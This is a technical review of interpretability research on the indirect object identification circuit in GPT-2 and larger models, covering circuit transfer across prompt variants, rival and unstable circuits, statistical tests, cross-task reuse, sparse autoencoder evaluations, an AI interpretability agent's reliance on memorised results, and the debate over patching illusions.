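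They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts of each variant, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 other prompts. Write Cᵢ for the circuit found on variant i and f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) for its faithfulness on variant j. The cost of using the wrong variant's circuit is then

shortfall = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor, estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. The table shows the number of pairs of variants tested in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, excluding tasks that a model does badly.

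| Task | Pairs | Both directions work | Only one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

With each direction counted separately, 100 of the 272 transfers failed, including 22 of the 42 on IOI. About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. Some of its failures were severe. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions. Other failures were slight. Among the seven pairs in which neither direction worked, one transferred circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the variant's own circuit.

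A one-way failure is weak evidence that a model uses two mechanisms, because one circuit may be better than the other. The GPT-2 results for IOI suggest that this happens. Rai and colleagues found one circuit on prompts that mention the giver first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". On four of the other six variants, this circuit was more faithful than the one found on that variant. On passive sentences, for instance, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.52 for the passive circuit. A circuit from a poor search can easily be less faithful than another circuit on both sets of prompts, even if the model works the same way on both.

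The noise floor reflects the choice of test prompts, but not the chance that a second search on the same variant would return a different circuit. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts in half and searched each half, the two circuits had a Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) of 0.58. The median similarity was almost as high for pairs that transferred in only one direction (0.55) or in both (0.54), but it was 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

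Rai and colleagues therefore make their strongest claim only about those seven pairs. Three of them are the switch from names to letters, where each circuit failed on the other's prompts in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on the ordinary prompts, where the ordinary circuit scored 0.73. However, the letter prompts change more than the vocabulary. They end in "Person X gave a drink to Person", so the word just before the answer has already occurred several times, each time followed by one of the two candidates. A model could use that pattern, which the prompts with names lack.

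If examples of one task rely on different mechanisms, a researcher could sort them before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues tried clustering prompts by their EAP-IG scores. For all seven of the clearest pairs of variants, the clusters largely separated the two variants, and for four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups, so the method can't yet settle the ambiguous cases.

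One of the IOI variants resembles DoubleIO because it adds "Mary was talking on the phone" before John gives the drink. GPT-2 small's accuracy on these prompts was only 68.4%, whereas Llama and Qwen scored at least 99.8%, so the extra mention seems to be a problem only for the small model. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary two-person circuit scored 0.61 on these prompts and did not show the inflated performance that Nainani and colleagues had found. The difference is probably because these circuits are not restricted to particular positions and the corrupted prompts change only the giver's name, so the ablation preserves the information that Mary's name occurs twice.

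### Rewording the same prompt

Wording can also vary while the names and events stay the same. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues used five paraphrases of each prompt for twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed the templates, and the researchers checked them by hand and with scripts. Among other requirements, a paraphrase had to end in the same token as the original and could not hint at the answer. One IOI paraphrase turns the last clause into "It was at the store that John gave a drink to".

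For each version, they calculated the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, on which they base their ranking of components. They then compared two averages over 100 prompts per task:

ratio = distance between paraphrases of one prompt / distance between different prompts

A low ratio means that rewording a prompt changes the gradient much less than choosing another prompt does. The ratio was 0.13 for the simplest subject-verb agreement task and 0.34 for Greater-Than. The highest ratios were 0.81, for a task about the colours of objects, and 0.57, for IOI.

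This ranking partly reflects how the researchers made the paraphrases. For two of the agreement tasks, they left the original sentence intact and put a frame around it, such as "The novel records that", and the ratios were 0.13 and 0.19. For a third, they altered the sentence itself, and the ratio was 0.46. The IOI paraphrases also restructure the sentence, so the high ratio for IOI doesn't prove that the task is unusually sensitive to wording. A change in gradients alone also doesn't show that a circuit found on one wording would fail on another.

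The head rankings are more informative about the circuit. After averaging over the paraphrases, the ten highest-ranked heads for IOI were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found. The name movers had an average rank of 2.3 and the S-inhibition heads 5.8. The method was worse than EAP at finding the induction and duplicate-token heads. The later part of the circuit therefore seems to hold when the prompts are reworded, while the evidence for the earlier part is weaker. But these paraphrases repeat only one name, so they don't test the three-step procedure the way DoubleIO does.

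### One head on ordinary text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues dropped the task altogether and studied what head 10.7 does across ordinary web text. This head is one of the two negative name movers that lower the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues had seen early signs that such heads also lower the logit of the right answer on other tasks, but they couldn't explain from their prompts why a model would contain them.

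McDougall and colleagues found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. They call this general behaviour copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers may predict "love" again, and lowering its logit helps make "war" the top prediction. The head improves predictions overall because language models tend to give too much probability to words already in their context.

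IOI is then a special case in which the word the model is about to copy is correct. The name movers favour "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 responds as it would to any other repeated word. On IOI prompts alone, a head that opposes names looks the same as one that opposes copying, because the word to be copied is always a name.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by ablating everything else the head does. About 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The other 23% may include further functions, and the result covers only one of the circuit's 26 heads. But they measured this on a broad sample of text, whereas the label "negative name mover" came from 15 sentence templates.

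## Does each task have one circuit of its own?

Head 10.7 lowers the logits of repeated words throughout ordinary text, so at least one part of the IOI circuit isn't specific to IOI. Whole circuits may also serve more than one task, and one task may have several circuits that explain it equally well. Anyone who speaks of "the IOI circuit" assumes that the task has only one circuit and that the circuit serves only that task.

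### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers can test every subgraph of a network with a handful of neurons, but a language model has far too many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subgraph of one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

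They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps. A gate fits a neuron if one can divide the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate's output. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all.

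Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to swapped-in values exactly as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that models trained on many tasks are less ambiguous.

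These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so many explanations can fit by luck. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, so richer inputs don't remove the problem.

### Rival circuits for IOI

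Chen, Jin, Niu and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their method learns a mask over the edges. After finding one circuit, R, it searches again with an added penalty for using the same edges:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

E is the set of all edges in the model, and σ(lₑ), a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the new search favours keeping edge e. The rest of the objective rewards circuits that give the right answers with few edges and whose removal leaves the model unable to do the task.

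For IOI, this produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Across nine sets of prompts, including Docstring and several kinds of grammatical agreement, similarity ranged from 0.041 to 0.110, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

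Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. The contributions of edges to the logits are roughly additive. If four edges add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, the first and last together do as well as the middle two. With thousands of edges, an enormous number of different sets of edges have nearly equal totals, and a small difference in the total doesn't change which name gets the higher logit.

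The two IOI circuits are less independent than their low overlap suggests. A and B share 96 edges despite the penalty, about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of these sizes, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Removing A from the full model also lowers accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 1,193 of B's edges remain. In the imaginary OR model that Wang and colleagues used to explain completeness, the second circuit would have kept the answer right. In GPT-2, either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the remaining edges outside B interfere with it.

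Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times and found IOI circuits with only 11 edges in common, which they take as evidence against a common core. But the number of edges shared by all the circuits can only fall or stay the same as more circuits are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. Those 11 edges alone also give an accuracy of over 90%, which seems to be evidence for a common core.

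The researchers then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and the value input of head 10.7 to the output. With this path alone, the model chooses the right name on 86.7% of prompts. That is surprising because head 10.7 normally lowers the logit of "Mary".

The missing edges suggest an untested explanation. Without input to its query and key, the head can't single out a name and should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the logits of the words it attends to, and the logit for "John" would fall further because the name occurs twice. The circuit would get the right answer by counting names, using a head that works against that answer in the intact model.

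How much the circuits found for a task differ also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another mask-learning method, to compare IOI circuits from different random starting points. The lowest Jaccard similarity between any two circuits was 0.064 when they only had to give the right answer, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. Some of the rival circuits therefore exist only because an accuracy test is so easy to pass.

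### Circuits that change from run to run

Researchers can also get different circuits for the same task without looking for alternatives. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the same prompts with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each sample. They did this for IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. The average Jaccard similarity between circuits was 0.561, close to the 0.58 that Rai and colleagues found for two halves of one prompt set. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

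Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Applying a cut-off then turns small differences in the average scores into different lists of edges.

Circuits from newly generated prompts had a similarity of 0.790, well above the 0.561 for circuits from resampled prompts. This is hard to explain if sampling noise is the main problem, because circuits from new prompt sets of the same size should then vary about as much as those from resampled sets.

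Changing the method's settings also changed the circuit. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings produced Greater-Than circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19 to 20% of prompts. Two of those six circuits, one with 10 edges and the other with 28, shared only three edges, based on their reported similarity of 0.086. The same test on IOI gives little evidence about whether that task has several good circuits, because every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

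Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Instability can come from too few prompts or a poor approximation, and better methods could reduce it. If a task is non-identifiable, several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, and researchers could not choose between them even with unlimited data.

### Five statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

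- **Equivalence:** On each prompt, compare the circuit's score with the full model's. The circuit should score higher about half the time. It fails if the data show that its share of wins lies outside the range from 40 to 60%.
- **Independence:** Remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. It fails if they are related.
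- **Minimality:** Measure how much the circuit's score changes when one edge is removed. For comparison, add a random path to the circuit and remove an edge from that path, many times over. A necessary edge should matter more than at least 90% of these presumably useless ones. The circuit fails if any of its edges clearly falls short.

Shi and colleagues applied them to six circuits. Two were in compiled Tracr models, and one was an induction circuit in a small transformer.

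| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a string | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't rule the claim out, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

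Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about 50% in the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. These minimality failures are also evidence against uniqueness, because each removal leaves another circuit that is about as faithful as the published one.

The other two tests compare a circuit with random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges, while the Docstring and induction circuits passed when they had 30%. To pass the partial necessity test, removing the circuit must do more damage than removing a random one of the same size in at least 90% of cases. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, and all but Docstring passed when they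 came from anywhere in the model. The published circuits are therefore much better than arbitrary subgraphs, though most fall well short of the ideal.

### One circuit for two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked whether GPT-2 Medium uses its IOI circuit for other tasks. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, in which each prompt gives a solved example followed by a new question. The question might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the colour of the pencil.

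Path patching identified 29 important heads for IOI and 28 for Colored Objects. The two tasks share 25 of the 32 distinct heads, or 78%. In both, early heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and late mover heads copy the answer from the prompt. The circuits differ in the middle, where IOI uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from the wrong name. Colored Objects instead uses three "content gatherer" heads, which pass the movers information about which object the question is about.

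The model was right on only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head from the IOI circuit to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise alone proves little, because the intervention relied on knowing which colours were wrong. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, which is more informative because it matches how the IOI circuit works.

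Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same algorithm for IOI and Colored Objects. But they chose Colored Objects because its solution resembled that of IOI. Both tasks also end with copying a word from the prompt, so the shared movers may reflect only this last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with two tasks that end in "yes" or "no".

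Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. Only three of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's Greater-Than circuit also belonged to the IOI circuit. Of the 16 components in the circuit for naming capital cities, four belonged to both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all four were mover heads.

The overlap also shrank with model size. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, IOI and Colored Objects shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Some of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers on both tasks, so heads may play the same role across tasks even when the most important heads differ.

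### Six tasks in five models

A component can appear in two circuits because the tasks share an algorithm, or because every task depends on that component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tried to distinguish these cases. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colours and two sets of science questions.

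For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's components and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. A task's consensus circuit, S, contains the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. Two scores follow:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

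Both drops are in accuracy on the same task. If ablating the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowered it by 55 points on average, the gap would be 5 points. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy, on average, about as much as ablating the task's own.

The study used EAP-IG and RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. It also repeated the analysis with single MLP neurons as the units.

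| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but barely specific to their task. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but the consensus circuit contains only a few per cent of the neurons used on each prompt. Indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied task, is an exception to this specificity, since ablating its neuron circuit didn't change accuracy on the task.

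The overlaps between circuits are more troubling. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Two circuits with 10 components each have a similarity of 4/16, or 0.25, if they share four components, and 7/13, or 0.54, if they share seven. At that size, changing the method would replace about six of the ten components, while changing the task would replace about three.

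### What would explain the overlap?

Every task may need the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six consensus circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work, such as turning words into a form that later layers can use. If so, they are part of how the model solves IOI, but naming them doesn't explain what is particular to IOI. Shared MLP blocks can't account for the overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, since their 78% counts only attention heads.

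The units may also be too coarse, since an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. The larger specificity gap for neurons supports this. So does a smaller test on Gemma 2 2B, in which circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits. If so, a circuit of whole blocks shows roughly where a mechanism is but doesn't identify it.

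With units this large, some overlap is also unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23. Only 26 of the components are MLP blocks, but MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. If two circuits each consisted of 23 of the 26 blocks, they would share at least 20, whatever the tasks. High reuse across prompts would be just as unavoidable, so for these models neither the overlap nor the reuse figure is good evidence about how the tasks work.

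Redundancy would explain why one task has several circuits, but not why different tasks share one. If GPT-2 can reach the same answer by several routes, each circuit could describe a real mechanism without being the only one, and disabling one route might leave the behaviour intact. The backup heads show that some redundancy exists, but circuits A and B are poor evidence for two complete routes, because removing either one reduces accuracy to about chance.

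The discovery methods probably cause much of the disagreement. EAP-IG and RelP rank components differently on the same prompt (average correlation of 0.36), and their circuits contain different proportions of heads and MLP blocks. At least one of them must be a poor guide to what matters for the task. If the methods are the main cause, low overlap doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms, but a researcher who has run only one method also has little basis for claiming to have found the mechanism.

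How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But disabling one ability without harming others does require a circuit specific to that ability. Li and Subramani found only one clear case, addition, among their circuits of heads and MLP blocks. In pairwise comparisons, ablating only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with the other task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

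## What are the risks of relying on one task?

Anyone who tested Li and Subramani's neuron circuits only on indirect object identification (IOI) would have wrongly concluded that such circuits aren't specific to their tasks. Yet many beliefs about interpretability methods rest on IOI because it is the task people know best.

### Choosing tasks that look solvable

Wang and colleagues picked IOI largely because a person can write down a short procedure for it, which they expected to make the mechanism easier to find. They acknowledge that this probably makes the task unrepresentative, since they suspect that most language model behaviours consist of many correlations and rules of thumb spread across the network. If researchers study only behaviours that seem to have a tidy algorithm, they learn little about how common such algorithms are, even if they find one each time. More successes of the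 same kind wouldn't help, because the bias comes from how they choose tasks.

The best reply is that IOI was only meant to test whether anyone could trace a natural behaviour through a real language model, and one success is enough to show that. But the success was incomplete, partly because the MLP blocks remain unexplained. The logit difference also varies between IOI prompts by about 40% of its average, and Wang and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They thought the model probably uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that they had found the one that was most active overall. So even on a task chosen for its simplicity, the model's behaviour may be more complicated than the published circuit suggests.

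### Tuning a method to a familiar answer

Every discovery method has settings that researchers must choose. For example, Conmy and colleagues recommended the KL divergence for ACDC partly because it recovered the known circuits. Tuning does no harm if the final test uses a different circuit, but so few circuits are well studied that researchers often tune and test on the same one.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that break activations down into many features, provide a clear example. Nobody knows which features GPT-2 really uses, so there is no answer key for grading an SAE. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made a substitute for IOI. They described each prompt by three attributes that the published circuit uses: the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For a given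 attention head, they then wrote

activation ≈ average + u(right name is Mary) + u(repeated name is John) + u(right name comes first)

The first term is the average over all IOI prompts. Each vector u is the average over prompts with a given attribute, minus the overall average. To make the model behave as if the prompt had mentioned Mike instead of Mary, one subtracts the vector for Mary and adds the vector for Mike. These hand-made features controlled the model well enough to serve as a standard.

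An SAE has no feature labelled "Mary", so the editing test chooses features without using labels. The experimenters run the original prompt and the version with Mike, and list the SAE features that are active on each. A greedy search then picks a few features to remove and a few to add, to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the one from the Mike prompt. If the SAE has separated the name from everything else, swapping a few features should be enough to change the name.

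In May 2024, Makelov and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found interpretable features, but that these controlled the model less well than hand-made features. SAEs also tended to miss the weaker of two relevant attributes and to split a two-valued attribute into many features that were hard to interpret.

A month later, the same researchers called their way of choosing SAEs "unfair to SAEs". In their follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), they improved the training and searched more carefully. At each place in the circuit, they trained SAEs with four sparsity penalties, saved each one at 14 points during training, and kept whichever of the 56 versions gave edits closest to the target. When edits could only exchange two features, a newer design called the gated SAE nearly matched the hand-made features, although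 its edits removed more of the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, a workshop paper, describes the earlier tests as mostly exploratory. The conference version of the first paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025), calls the newer SAEs "competitive with supervised features".

Part of the change therefore came from looking harder for SAEs that pass this test. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour couldn't do the same search, because it requires knowing which attributes matter and having prompts that differ in just one of them.

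Two results partly answer this objection. Sparser SAEs tended to give better edits, and one can measure sparsity on any text. The researchers also tried Top-K SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of active features. They used only the last stage of training, which left less room for selection, and these SAEs still did better than the gated ones in most comparisons. But they set the number of active features to three because they believed that IOI involves three features, a choice that depended on years of work on the task.

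Some SAEs trained on IOI prompts also worked well for editing, but researchers who want to understand a whole model train SAEs on general text. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses on their benchmark of several tasks.

### When the AI researcher already knows the answer

Researchers have begun to use AI agents for circuit analysis, and the obvious test is to have an agent repeat a published study. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025. They gave it 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in a published circuit, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and convert a component's output into word predictions.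 In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish them. A second step grouped components with similar roles.

The test covered six published circuits: IOI in GPT-2 small and in a Pythia model, Greater-Than, Acronym, Colored Objects, and an entity-tracking task about the contents of boxes. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the human descriptions. The agent seemed competitive with the published analyses, as did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and explained them in one pass.

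The researchers then asked Claude, without experiments or web access, what it knew about the IOI circuit. It listed all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. It also listed the three duplicate-token heads but added two wrong ones. GPT-5, the judge, also knew part of the answer, though its recall was patchier. It named two of the name movers correctly but wrongly gave 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and attributed the study to Anthropic.

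Claude could recite most of the circuit on request, but this prior knowledge would have been easy to miss. During the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the original terminology, and its answers weren't perfect.

To see how much the systems relied on recall, Haklay and colleagues replaced part of each experimental result with a shuffled copy:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

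If Claude were only reciting what it remembered about indirect object identification (IOI), its accuracy should not depend on the noise level α. Its accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially when α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence, at least when the evidence was bad enough to mislead it. The stable results at lower noise are ambiguous, because Claude could have either remembered the pattern or recovered it by comparing prompts. For example, if a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the right name, that weight shrinks to about 0.32 at α = 0.6, and a random word may receive 0.48. But if the random word differs from prompt to prompt, the right name still stands out over several prompts.

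A model can also get the right answer without doing the research by guessing, rather than memorising, the mechanism. Claude said that it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit and couldn't name any heads, but from one example it gave a general account that was broadly consistent with the published one. Selecting tidy tasks makes this problem worse, because a task with an obvious procedure has few plausible mechanisms to guess from.

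The proposed remedy compares heads by exchanging their weights, without using human answers. If two heads do the same job, the exchange should hardly affect the model. Haklay and colleagues exchanged the weights that control where each head attends and, separately, those that control what it writes. They measured how far each exchange shifted the model's predictions and averaged the two shifts to get a distance between the heads. A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

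| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The last column shows how well the score predicts agreement with the published groups. The score predicts agreement best on the standard example, IOI in GPT-2 small, and has almost no predictive value on the same task in Pythia. Anyone who had validated the score only on the standard example would have trusted it too much.

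The score also can't detect memorisation. An agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 small would get 0.21, far above the real agent's average. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved. New tasks and private test sets would address recall more directly, though private tests don't prevent informed guessing.

### A general warning drawn from IOI

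IOI has also served as evidence about methods that people use on many other tasks. One such method patches only part of a component's activation, since a component may carry several kinds of information at once. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the activations on two prompts, the patched activation is

b + (a·v − b·v)v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction for which this swap changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model does not always store the information along that direction, even when the swap works.

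Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter patches from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds even though the intact network uses neither of the first two units to produce its answer. The first unit differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but has the same value for every input. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second.

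Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal about the position to avoid. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction inside this block and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the opening names, using names and templates absent from the DAS training data.

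| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "disconnected" part lies in dimensions that don't affect later computation. The MLP block has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. In the residual stream, the researchers counted a dimension as connected if it could affect the name movers' queries. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, as expected of an illusion, but barely changes the effect of the residual stream direction. When the researchers replaced the MLP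 block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

We need evidence that the block doesn't carry the position signal before we can call the first direction an illusion. Some of that evidence comes from the published circuit, which is least informative about MLP blocks. Patching the whole block also suggests that it doesn't carry the signal, but Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two real signals that cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because a block with random weights also contains such a direction.

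Researchers who had developed DAS objected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the IOI experiment and got much the same results, but interpreted them differently. Patching produced the intended answer on 70% of prompts in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They consider 4% a failure to find anything, since the model does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. They also point out that a patch can remove half the logit difference without changing an answer, for instance by lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%.

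That example is far from typical of IOI. On a prompt with an average logit difference of 3.5, removing 46.7% of the difference lowers the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component when several in the circuit contribute to the same signal.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the test would reject a correct explanation. They applied it to the third unit in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one, and patching without the unit's disconnected part gave 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1, and the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the direction brings the output back to 5, contrary to what Wu and colleagues expected. However, the illusory direction then also gives 5, because the network has one output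 and therefore only one connected direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in the example meant to illustrate it.

Wu and colleagues also question the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a method that finds such directions has found a fact about the network. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything an intervention could do, but a route that operates only during the experiment doesn't explain how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

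### What one task can refute

Success on one task can't establish that a method always works, though one clear failure can refute that claim. The illusion in GPT-2 is evidence that patching a direction can change the answer as expected even when the direction doesn't carry the feature, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion is common because an unused MLP block between two communicating parts of a model will usually contain one direction that differs between the prompts and another through which the block could affect the answer. Combining these directions produces the illusion. They also found it when changing facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues criticise this experiment because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The claim that the illusion is common therefore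 depends more on this general algebraic argument than on IOI.

DAS found a convincing direction in the residual stream on IOI, but one success doesn't make every direction found there trustworthy. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because all updates to a position pass through it, which is a good reason to look there first.

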